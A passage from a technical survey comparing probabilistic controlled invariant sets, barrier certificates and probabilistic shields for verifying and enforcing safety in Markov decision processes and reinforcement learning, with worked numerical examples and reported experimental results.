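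A barrier certificate starts from B instead of F_N and adds c at each step instead of averaging. Laurenti and Lahijanian separate these two changes. The first alone gives an upper bound that is no easier to compute than the original, so the reduction in computation comes from adding c. Choosing B close to F_N loosens the bound only slightly at the horizon but requires a large c.

For the four-state robot starting in a, the three calculations give these failure probabilities:

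| Steps | Exact value | PCIS calculation with Q = {D, a} | Best certificate with constant c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0182 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0217 |
| 4 | 0.0216 | 0.05 | 0.0217 |
| no limit | 0.0217 | 0.05 | 0.0217 |

The PCIS figure is too high at every horizon because it counts a visit to b as a failure. The certificate is exact for an infinite horizon and loose for a short one.

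In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the recursion. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* obtains the finite-horizon safety probability as the unique solution of a parabolic equation.

### The price of a constant drift allowance

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare several bounds for the 10-step random walk described earlier. The true staying probability is 0.9884.

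| Method | Staying probability it proves |
|---|---|
| Polynomial certificate, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural certificate | 0.802 |
| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |

The grid method also approximates the recursion. At each time step it gives every cell the worst value of any state in that cell, so the bound holds for every state there. Using the best value instead gives a bound from the other side. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the grid's values converge to the true ones as the cells shrink. Certificates have no such guarantee in general, and here the polynomials stop improving at degree 12. Still, the coarse grid gives a worse bound than the fourth-degree polynomial.

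A quadratic can prove much more than the entry for degree 2 suggests. The function B(x) = x² is at least 1 outside the safe range from −1 to 1 and at most 0.25² = 0.0625 at the start, and its expected value grows by 0.1² = 0.01 per step. It proves a staying probability of 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375, almost as much as the polynomial of degree 16. A function that is flat in the middle does better than any of the certificate entries. One example is the function that is 0 for |x| ≤ 0.117 and ((|x| − 0.117)/0.883)² elsewhere. Its expected growth is at most 0.01/0.883², about 0.0128, per step, and it proves 0.849.

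But no choice of B can close the gap. The proof of the B(x₀) + cN bound also works for a run that ends at a random time, as long as the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far. The bound therefore cannot be lower than the failure probability under the worst stopping rule that averages N steps. In the random walk, a bad rule stops runs that drift towards the middle and uses the saved steps to continue runs near the edge. A rough calculation puts the failure probability under the worst rule at about 0.13, so no certificate with a constant c can prove a safety probability much above 0.87.

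The same effect occurs in the robot example. Suppose the robot doesn't start in one run out of 11. In the other ten, it drives carefully from a for one step and takes a second step only if the first brings it to b. A run that starts lasts 1.1 steps on average, so the average over all runs is one step. The crash probability is (10/11) · 0.02 = 1/55. This is exactly the bound that the linear programme returned for a single step, although the robot cannot crash in a single step.

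One way to reduce the loss is to let the allowed growth depend on the state. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, allow the expected next value to be as high as λB(x) + c for any λ > 0. (They write 1/α for λ and β for c.) Santoyo and colleagues used λ < 1 for systems that contract, but λ may also be greater than 1, and c may be negative. With k steps remaining, the bound on the failure probability is

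λ^k · B(x) + c · (1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1))

The proof by induction requires this expression to be at least 1 at unsafe states for every k up to N. Older conditions ensure this by requiring λ + c ≥ 1. Chen and colleagues point out that the expression is monotone in k, so checking it at k = 0 and k = N is enough and the restriction on λ and c is unnecessary.

For the robot with N = 1, careful driving satisfies the condition with λ = 10, c = 0 and B = (0, 0.00021, 0.021, 1) for D, a, b and X. The bound from a is 10 · 0.00021 = 0.0021, compared with 0.0182 for a constant allowance. The relaxed condition itself does not always tighten the bound. Chen and colleagues test it on two systems and get tighter bounds than the older martingale conditions in one of them. In the other, a random walk over 20 steps, the bounds are identical wherever the older conditions give a valid one.

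### From an invariant set to a certificate

Every infinite-horizon PCIS made up of safe states gives a barrier certificate with c = 0. Let P be the PCIS and g(x) the highest probability of staying in P forever from x. Define

B(x) = 1 − g(x) for every x in P, and B(x) = 1 for every other state

B is never negative and equals 1 on unsafe states. At a state x in P, the best action u satisfies the fixed-point equation of Gao and colleagues, in which g(x) equals the sum of T(y | x, u) · g(y) over the states y in P. Therefore

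Σ T(y | x, u) · B(y) = 1 − Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y) = 1 − g(x) = B(x)

where the first sum covers all states and the second only those in P. At a safe state outside P, B is 1 and its expected next value cannot be higher. The growth condition thus holds everywhere with c = 0. Since g is at least 1 − ε in P, the certificate proves a failure probability of at most ε from every state there, and less from states with a higher staying probability.

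With ε = 0.06, the robot's largest PCIS is {D, a}, where g is 1 at D and 0.95 at a. The resulting certificate, (0, 0.05, 1, 1), is valid, but its value at a is more than twice the tight certificate's 0.0217.

If P is replaced by the whole safe region, the construction gives the least failure probabilities, and no certificate with c = 0 can be lower. *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (2018) proves a corresponding result for programs that make random choices. The probability of reaching a bad state is the least solution of a recursive equation like the one above. A non-negative supermartingale used as a certificate is a function that does not increase anywhere when the right-hand side of this equation is applied to it. Every such function is at least as high as the least solution, and the least solution is itself one of them, so if the probability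 of reaching a bad state is within the required bound, some certificate proves it.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) also relaxes the recursive equations to obtain necessary and sufficient conditions for infinite-horizon safety in discrete time. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) considers continuous functions for reaching a target safely, and describes converse results for stochastic systems as comparatively underexplored.

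The recursion bounds the infinite-horizon failure probability from below, since k updates give the probability of failing within k steps. A certificate bounds it from above. For the robot in state a, four updates give 0.0216 and the certificate, rounded up, gives 0.0218, so the true value lies between them.

### Why a certificate does not give an invariant set

The construction does not work in reverse. Under the robot's tight certificate, the states with B ≤ 0.04 are D and a. But {D, a} is not a PCIS for ε = 0.04, because the robot can stay in it with probability at most 0.95. The certificate bounds the probability of reaching X, and careful driving keeps that probability low even though one run in ten passes through b, where B is 0.2174. In general, the states with B ≤ ε belong to the maximal probabilistic safe set, and runs that start in that set may leave it and return.

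A certificate with c = 0 does give an invariant set if B jumps at the edge of the set. Suppose B is at least w outside a set S of safe states. By Ville's inequality, a run from x leaves S with probability at most B(x)/w. If B is at most εw throughout S, then S is a PCIS with tolerance ε. In the robot example, the bound on the probability of leaving {D, a} is the 0.1 found earlier, so the certificate proves that {D, a} is a PCIS with tolerance 0.1. Fast driving achieves a tolerance of 0.05, but the tight certificate does not permit fast driving.

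In a continuous space with a continuous B, the values just inside and just outside the edge of S are nearly equal, so this argument gives no useful tolerance. One of the systems that Chen and colleagues study shows how large the difference can be:

x′ = (w − 0.5) · x

where w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the safe range is from −1 to 1. Each step multiplies the position by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. With B(x) = x⁴, the expected next value is 0.7625x⁴, so the growth condition holds with c = 0 and the probability of ever failing from x is at most x⁴. It is at most 0.01 from every position with |x| ≤ 0.316.

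The only nonempty PCIS with a tolerance of 0.01 is the single point x = 0. In any larger set, a state farthest from zero has a 0.25 probability of moving farther out at the next step and so leaving the set. (If the set has no farthest state, states near its outer limit leave with nearly the same probability.) Most of these departures are harmless, because the state tends to drift back towards zero. The barrier certificate is loose near the edge of the safe range. Starting from −0.9, it gives a bound of 0.656 on the failure probability, while Chen and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.2321 over 50 steps.

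### Extending a finite horizon

A run that has stayed in an N-step PCIS for N steps is again at a state from which some policy can keep it there for another N. Restarting the policy m times in this way gives

probability of staying for mN steps ≥ (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.02 and N = 50, the bound is 0.98^10, or about 0.817, over 500 steps. A one-step set gives a much weaker guarantee over long periods. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set is only 0.99^100, or about 0.366, over 100 steps. This argument does not work for the maximal probabilistic safe set, because after N steps the run may be at a safe state outside it.

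The bound from a certificate grows linearly with N, and how fast depends on how it divides between B(x₀) and c. The three certificates below all prove a staying probability of 0.98 over 50 steps:

| Steps | PCIS, policy restarted every 50 steps | B(x₀) = 0, c = 0.0004 | B(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0002 | B(x₀) = 0.02, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.817 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
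| 1,000 | 0.668 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | 0.364 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.133 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

A designer who needs a guarantee for an uncertain length of time should prefer a small c to a small B(x₀), if the system allows it. The objective γ + cN reflects this preference only through the choice of N, which sets the weight on c.

A one-step PCIS also gives a barrier certificate directly. Let B be 0 inside the set and 1 outside it, with c = ε. For this B, the contracting bound of Santoyo and colleagues is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which equals the bound from applying the one-step guarantee N times.

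Repeating the N-step guarantee can give a far too pessimistic bound, because the calculation starts each new block of N steps at the worst state in the set. In the heated room, the worst start is at the lower limit of 23 °C. Even at full power, the expected next temperature is 24.2 °C, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the limit, so the room falls below it in the first minute with probability 0.008. After that, a controller can aim for 25.5 °C at almost every step, and the risk soon falls below one in a million per minute. Such a controller keeps the room in range for 500 minutes with probability about 0.99, whereas repeating the 50-minute guarantee, with its tolerance of 0.02, gives a lower bound of only 0.817. Running the recursion for the full 500 steps would account for this difference.

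### Gaussian noise and the infinite horizon

For a bounded safe set with Gaussian noise added at every step, neither method can give a useful infinite-horizon guarantee. Suppose the controller chooses the mean of the next state, and the noise has standard deviation σ > 0 in some direction in which the safe set has width d. The next state is most likely to land in an interval of width d if its mean is at the centre. Even with unlimited control power, the system therefore leaves the safe set at each step with probability at least

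δ = 2 · Φ(−d/(2σ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability of staying for N steps is at most (1 − δ)^N, which falls to zero as N grows. So no infinite-horizon PCIS with ε < 1 exists. Every certificate with c = 0 has B ≥ 1 at all safe states, because B cannot be lower than the failure probability.

In this case g = 0 is the only solution to the infinite-horizon equation for the staying probability, since each update multiplies the largest value by at most 1 − δ. There is no longer a choice among several solutions, but there is also no infinite-horizon guarantee, because the staying probability is zero. For processes without a control input, *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* examines a condition that earlier work had used to ensure a unique solution, and finds that it holds only when the solution is similarly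 trivial.

The limit may matter little in practice for a particular system. In the heated room, d is 5 and σ is 0.5, so δ is about 5.7 · 10⁻⁷ per minute. An ideal heater would keep the room in range for about 3.3 years on average. Under any controller, the probability of leaving the range is at least 0.26 over one year, but the lower bound for one day is below 0.001. A designer can still obtain a strong guarantee for a day, but has to state the horizon.

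The argument needs a bounded safe set. If the system can move away from danger indefinitely, it may never enter the unsafe region, even when the noise has unbounded support. Mathiesen and colleagues' statement that such noise makes the system certain to enter any unsafe region eventually is therefore too broad. Suppose an insurer's capital follows x′ = x + 1 + w, where w is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and capital at or below 0 means ruin. The expected next value of B(x) = exp(−2x) equals B(x), so B is a certificate with c = 0. An insurer that starts with a capital of 3 has a probability of at most exp(−6), about 0.0025, of ever being ruined.

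The noise must also persist. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* notes that infinite-horizon guarantees from supermartingales require a stable system whose noise vanishes at its equilibrium. The system x′ = (w − 0.5) · x is an example, because its noise is proportional to x. The insurer is not, so the requirement applies to systems that must stay in a bounded region.

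Anand and colleagues, among others, avoid the problem in their infinite-horizon certificates by assuming that the state never leaves a given region. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it can seem conservative for a bounded set with unbounded noise. Chen and colleagues say research moved to finite horizons because infinite-horizon safety is difficult to achieve in most practical systems.

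### When a computation fails

If the outer loop of the PCIS method returns the empty set for a finite MDP, the region contains no PCIS for that horizon and tolerance. For an infinite horizon, the existence theorem of Gao and colleagues implies that a finite region where some state has a positive staying probability must contain a robust controlled invariant set, which is a PCIS for every tolerance. An empty result for any ε < 1 therefore means that the system eventually leaves the region, whatever its starting state and policy. If the region contains all the safe states, a certificate with c = 0 must then be at least 1 everywhere.

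Over a finite horizon, both methods can fail to certify a task that carries no risk. Consider a battery that starts at charge 3, loses one unit per step, and becomes unsafe at charge 0. A two-step task is certain to succeed. But the PCIS loop with N = 2 first removes charges 2 and 1, because both lead to 0 within two steps, and then removes charge 3, because the battery cannot stay there. With a constant c, the best bound a certificate can give on the failure probability is 2/3, achieved by B = (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for charges 3, 2, 1 and 0, with c = 1/3. The value recursion, or a certificate that changes with time, gives 0.

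In a continuous space, the grid correction or the restricted form of B may be the only cause of a failure.

| | PCIS | Barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | For every state in the set, some policy keeps the run in the set with probability at least 1 − ε | At every safe state, some action keeps the expected growth of B at or below c; every policy that uses only such actions has the stated bound |
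| Event it bounds | Leaving the set | Reaching an unsafe state |
| Finite horizon | Tolerance ε over N steps; staying probability of at least (1 − ε)^m over mN steps | Failure probability of at most B(x₀) + cN |
| Infinite horizon | In a finite MDP, requires a robust controlled invariant set | Requires c = 0 and B(x₀) < 1 |
| Dependence on the start state | One tolerance for all states in the set, and no guarantee outside it | A separate bound for each state |
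| Tightness | Exact for staying in the set if the MDP is finite; too pessimistic about accidents if runs can leave safely | Can be exact for an infinite horizon with c = 0; often loose for a finite horizon with constant c |
| Failed computation, finite MDP | No such set exists, but some start states may still be safe enough | With c = 0, an infinite horizon and an exact search, no policy meets the tolerance from every start state; over a finite horizon, inconclusive |
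| Failed computation, continuous space | Inconclusive if the grid correction could be the cause | Inconclusive if B has a restricted form |

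## Turning a set or a certificate into a shield

A PCIS or a barrier certificate shows that a safe enough policy exists. But a shielded agent follows its own policy, which may be random, depend on the whole history, or change as the agent learns. The shield must therefore test each proposed action individually, and the guarantee must hold for every sequence of actions that pass the test.

### Two tests for a proposed action

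Let P be a PCIS with tolerance ε, and let g(y) be the highest probability of staying in P from state y. In a state x of P, the PCIS test allows action u if

Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y) ≥ 1 − ε, summed over the states y in P

The left side is the probability of staying in P if the agent takes u now and follows the best policy afterwards. For a finite horizon, V_{k+1}(y) replaces g(y), so the allowed actions can change from step to step. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* proposes a shield of this kind, with a set estimated from data.

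The barrier test uses the growth condition of the certificate. It allows action u in a safe state x if

Σ T(y | x, u) · B(y) ≤ B(x) + c, summed over all states y

For the four-state robot in state a, the results depend on which set or certificate the shield uses:

| Shield | Careful | Fast | Allowed | Highest failure probability from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIS {D, a} with ε = 0.06 | 0.90, below 0.94 | 0.95, above 0.94 | fast | 0.05 |
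| Tight certificate, B(a) = 0.0217 | 0.0217, no growth | 0.05, growth | careful | 0.0217 |
| Loose certificate, B(a) = 0.05 | 0.024, no growth | 0.05, no growth | both | 0.05 |

All three shields keep the failure probability below 0.06. But the PCIS shield blocks the safer action, so an agent that would always drive carefully crashes more than twice as often with this shield as without it.

If the shield has access to the agent's action probabilities, it can apply the barrier test to the average over the agent's actions. For example, (0, 0.03, 0.224, 1) is a valid certificate for D, a, b and X with c = 0. Its expected next value from a is 0.0224 under careful driving and 0.05 under fast driving. Because 0.05 exceeds the certificate's value of 0.03 at a, a shield that tests each action separately would always block fast driving there, whereas one that tests the average can allow it with probability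 up to about 0.275 and still keep the failure probability from a at most 0.03.

### Why a threshold at every step is not enough

The PCIS test can pass a long series of risky actions. For example, suppose a machine has one working state, s, and two actions. The safe action always keeps it in s. The risky action breaks it with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves it in s. Since the safe action never fails, g(s) = 1.

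With ε = 0.05, the risky action passes the test because 0.95 · 1 is not below 0.95. If the machine survives, it returns to s, where the risky action passes again. An agent that always proposes this action breaks the machine within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401, about eight times the tolerance. Each test is calculated as if the best policy took over at the next step, but this agent proposes the risky action again.

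The PCIS test gives a weaker guarantee. Because g is at most 1, an allowed action keeps the next state in P with probability at least 1 − ε. Any agent behind the shield therefore stays in P for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. This is what a one-step PCIS guarantees, even if the designer computed P for 50 steps or an infinite horizon.

The barrier test does not have this gap, because the proof of the bound B(x₀) + cN uses only the fact that the expected value of B grows by at most c in each step, whatever happened before. This is true whenever every executed action passes the test, so the bound holds for any agent behind the shield, including one that randomises or is still learning.

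For the machine, the risky action raises the expected value of B from B(s) to at least 0.05 + 0.95 · B(s), an increase of at least 0.05 · (1 − B(s)). With c = 0, the test therefore blocks the risky action for any B(s) below 1. A drift allowance large enough to permit the action gives a bound of at least 0.5 over ten steps, so the designer would see the risk from the certificate.

The barrier test is stricter than the tolerance requires. An agent that takes the risky action once and then only the safe one fails with probability 0.05, which is within the tolerance. The test cannot allow this because its result depends only on the state, not on how often the agent has already taken the risky action. A certificate that changes with time could allow the risky action, but only at a step fixed in advance.

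A designer who has a PCIS can still use the barrier test, since B = 1 − g inside P and B = 1 outside it is a certificate. In P, the test then becomes

Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y) ≥ g(x) − c, summed over the states y in P

This compares an action with the best one available rather than with a fixed threshold. The failure probability over N steps is at most 1 − g(x₀) + cN. For the machine, a tolerance of 0.05 over ten steps gives c = 0.005, so at every step the shield would allow an action with a risk of 0.005 but not one with a risk of 0.05.

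### δ-shields

Early probabilistic shields also compared each action with the safest one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, published the design now known as the δ-shield. Let f(y) be the least failure probability from state y, and define the risk of an action as

r(x, u) = Σ T(y | x, u) · f(y), summed over all states y

The shield allows action u in state x if δ · r(x, u) is at most the smallest risk of any action in x, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the smallest risk, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. It allows the robot to drive fast from a if δ is at most about 0.43.

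Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would block them all. A relative threshold always allows the safest action.

They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The shield then used this model to calculate the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. A dot earned 10 points, each step cost 1 point, and the game ended with a gain of 500 points for collecting every dot or a loss of 500 for being caught. Jansen and colleagues report these averages over 300 training games:

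| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but ghosts still caught the player in many games. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to detect that they were about to surround the player. In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent.

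These results show that the shield helps a simple learning agent, but they don't bound its failure probability. Jansen and colleagues note that a sequence of bad choices can still make a violation likely. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages, the last of which fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. The risk of this action is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, less than twice the minimum of 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. An agent that takes it twice fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, almost three times the minimum.

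The relaxed barrier condition of Chen and colleagues bounds how far the risk can grow. Under a δ-shield, the expected next value of f is at most f(x)/δ. This is a growth condition with λ = 1/δ and c = 0, so the failure probability over N steps is at most f(x₀)/δ^N. In the three-stage example, two choices with δ = 0.5 give a bound of 0.4. The bound doubles with every further choice and soon becomes useless. If f(x₀) = 0, the bound is zero for any δ above 0, so the shield allows no risk.

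An additive δ-shield, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, is a barrier test with B = f and c = δ. Its failure probability over N steps is at most f(x₀) + δN, so a designer can get a finite-horizon guarantee by choosing a small enough δ. A δ chosen by trial and error gives no guarantee over a long run.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, which allows an action only if the failure probability is below a fixed limit even when the agent makes the worst possible choices afterward. For the robot, these worst-case failure probabilities are the values of the loose certificate. With a limit of 0.03, the rule allows careful driving from a, which has a worst-case failure probability of 0.024. But if the robot reaches b, its only action has a worst-case failure probability of 0.24, so the rule leaves it with no allowed action.

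### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

The classical shield guarantees safety and blocks actions only when necessary. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield with a failure tolerance ε > 0 can do the same. They call a shield safe if every agent using it fails with probability at most ε, and maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets this tolerance. They prove that in some MDPs no shield has both properties, even if it uses the entire history.

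The proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail, and the tolerance is 0.5. An agent that chooses the failing action on both sides fails with probability 1, so a safe shield has to intervene on at least one side. Suppose it intervenes on the left. A second agent that chooses the failing action only on the left fails with probability 0.5, which meets the tolerance. But on the left, both agents have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield must block the second agent too. The same argument applies if the shield intervenes on the right.

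Heck and colleagues extend the argument to every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict arises because a failure probability depends on what the agent would do on every possible path, but a shield has access only to the path taken so far. With zero tolerance there is no conflict, because any risk on the current path makes a policy unsafe, whatever it does on other paths.

A shield must therefore assume something about the paths it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on all other paths, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

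The optimistic shield adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones. For a path x₀, x₁, …, x_t, the sum is

R = Σ p_k · (r_k − f(x_k)), for k = 0 to t

where p_k is the probability of the path up to time k, given the agent's choices, and r_k is the risk of the agent's choice at time k, averaged over its actions if it randomises. The shield lets the latest choice through as long as R ≤ ε − f(x₀). Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

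The pessimistic shield adds up how much safer the choices have been than the most dangerous ones. Let f_max(x) be the highest failure probability that any policy can cause from x, and let q_k be the expected next value of f_max under the agent's choice at time k. The sum is

S = Σ p_k · (f_max(x_k) − q_k), for k = 0 to t

The shield allows the latest choice if S ≥ f_max(x₀) − ε. Both shields can store a running total instead of the whole path.

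With a tolerance of 0.03, both shields make the robot drive carefully when it first leaves a, unless it randomises. Both let it drive fast if it later returns from b, and the resulting failure probability is 0.024. The shields differ for an agent that drives fast with probability 0.25 the first time and carefully from then on. This agent fails with probability 0.0288, which is within the tolerance. The optimistic shield allows its first choice because R is 0.0071, below the limit of 0.0083. The pessimistic shield accounts for the possibility that the agent drives fast after returning from b. It blocks the choice because S is 0.0195, just short of the required 0.02.

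The optimistic shield never blocks a policy that meets the tolerance, but it guarantees only that the choices on any single path match those of some safe policy. This is enough for safety in the robot example, where every decision lies on the same path through a and b, but not in the coin-toss example. There, the failing action on either side makes R = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it on both sides and the agent fails with probability 1.

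The pessimistic shield is always safe, but in the coin-toss example it allows only the safe action. It blocks a choice only if the choices so far match those of some unsafe policy, as they often do early in a run.

### Saturated shields

In the coin-toss example, a shield can allow the failing action on one side only. Allowing anything more would make the shield unsafe, and Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. There are usually many saturated shields. Here, for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent choose the failing action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The worst failure probability is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

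| Shield | Failing action on the left | Failing action on the right | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | allowed | blocked | 0.5 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | blocked | allowed | 0.5 |

Every saturated shield allows at least the policies that the pessimistic shield allows. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and tolerance, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one.

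They approximate one from records of an agent's behaviour. Each record consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. The procedure is:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record and add its choice, together with the choices that lead to it, to those the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield allows.
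4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ε. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The shield is safe at every stage and agrees with some saturated shield on all the records it has processed. The order of the records matters because the shield may allow a useless risk that was proposed early and then block a valuable one proposed later. In the coin-toss example, whichever failing action comes first uses up the whole tolerance.

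An online version starts without records and adds the agent's proposals after each episode (one run of the task). It always blocks a new choice the first time, unless that choice is one of the safest. Updating the shield during an episode would make it unsafe. If the coin landed on the left, the shield would calculate that the failing action fits within the tolerance and allow it at once. It would do the same if the coin landed on the right, so the agent would fail either way.

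This method generalises slowly because histories rarely repeat exactly in a large task. Heck and colleagues therefore also build memoryless shields, whose decisions depend only on the current state and the proposed choice.

The comparison used the corridor, power-management and drone-delivery tasks described earlier, with three agents for each task: one trained only for reward, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. The table shows results for the agent trained only for reward, with a tolerance of 0.2. Each entry gives the share of actions allowed, followed by the failure probability.

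| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from records | Built online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100%, 0.125 | 2%, 0 | 74%, 0.125 | 97%, 0.125 | 94%, 0.125 | 74%, 0.125 |
| Power management | 100%, 0.479 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 91%, 0.097 | 87%, 0.062 | 92%, 0.155 |
| Drone, smaller model | 100%, 0.240 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 66%, 0.200 | 54%, 0.160 | 24%, 0.054 |
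| Drone, larger model | 100%, 0.912 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 74%, 0.200 | 73%, 0.197 | 16%, 0 |

The additive δ-shield often either blocked as much as the classical shield or let everything through. Its failure probability exceeded the tolerance in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and tolerance. In the corridor, it also blocked a quarter of the actions of an agent that met the tolerance without a shield. On the larger drone model, it allowed more actions than the safe shields and had a lower failure probability, but nothing guaranteed this result in advance.

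In all these tasks some policy avoids accidents altogether, so f(x₀) is 0 and the original δ-shield behaved like the classical one. The pessimistic shield was also far too cautious, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

The shields built from records or online gained much less when the tolerance was small. At the smallest tolerance tested (0.05 in the corridor and 0.01 elsewhere), the shield built from records allowed at most about four percentage points more actions than the classical shield in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, the cautious agent on the smaller drone model, the share of allowed actions rose from 55 to 83 per cent. These shields gained nothing for the random agent on that model, presumably because a random agent seldom repeats a history, although the memoryless shield did gain there.

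Building a permissive shield took about 40,000 steps in most tasks. The online version checked 700 to 1,800 choices per second in a Python prototype, which is fast enough for many control tasks.

### Carrying a risk budget in the state

In the machine example, the shield must allow the risky action once and then block it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) achieves this by adding a number to the state, called the safety level. This is the largest failure probability still acceptable from the current state onwards, and it starts at ε.

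At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, and also declares a budget α(y) for every possible next state y. The shield imposes two rules:

- The expected next budget may not exceed the current budget.
- The budget α(y) may not be lower than β(y), an upper bound on the least failure probability from y.

The bound β must be a barrier certificate with c = 0 that equals 1 on unsafe states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute it with interval iteration, because stopping value iteration early would understate the risk.

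The budget rule is a supermartingale condition. If q is the current budget, the pair (x, q) can be treated as the state of a larger MDP. The function B(x, q) = q is never negative, it is 1 on unsafe states because β is 1 there, and its expected value does not grow, by the first rule. B is therefore a barrier certificate with c = 0, and the probability of ever failing is at most its starting value, ε. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state their safety theorem for policies that depend only on the state and the budget, and the supermartingale argument extends it to policies that also depend on the history.

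In the machine example, a budget of 0.05 allows the risky action if the agent declares a budget of 0 for s, since 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.05. After that, only the safe action is allowed. An ordinary certificate with c = 0 cannot do this, because it assigns a single value to s.

The budget can also rise during a run. Suppose the robot starts in a with a budget of 0.03 and drives carefully:

1. It assigns a budget of 0 to the dock, where there is no danger, and 0.3 to b. The expected next budget is 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03.
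2. If it reaches b, it has a budget of 0.3. A crash uses 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, which leaves a budget of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for a return to a.
3. Back in a with a budget of 0.125, it may drive fast, which requires only 0.05.

The overall failure probability from the start is 0.024. Driving fast in the first step would require a budget of 0.05, so the shield blocks it.

The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues still applies to shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed choice. A budget shield also receives the agent's budgets, which the agent must declare before the random outcome is known. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and thereby choose between the two saturated shields with p = 1 and p = 0. However, the agent must learn to choose budgets, so a designer cannot simply place this shield behind a finished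 agent that proposes only actions.

When β equals the least failure probabilities, the best policy in the larger MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original. When β is slightly above them, the best reward in the larger MDP approaches that of the best safe policy as β approaches them, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below the tolerance.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimization on six tasks, with tolerances between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the tolerance throughout training. In the four grid tasks that reward reaching a goal, it earned the maximum reward or close to it. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent in the two bridge-crossing tasks, where the direct route leads through lava and the agent has to find a detour. Two standard methods that build the safety constraint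 into the learning algorithm, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimization, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The shield had an advantage in these comparisons because it was given the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other methods had to learn from experience.

*SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the method to nested requirements. In one example, the agent must have a probability of at least 0.9 of staying forever in states from which it can keep the probability of never having an accident at 0.6 or higher. In practice, a human might take over when the agent leaves those states.

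Their shield stores a promised probability of success for each probability in the requirement, so the rule runs in the opposite direction, and the present value may not exceed the expected next value. If the only requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the risk budget is 1 minus the promised probability, and the two rules are the same. With several requirements, a single policy must also be able to achieve all the next promised probabilities together.

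### Backup actions and empty action sets

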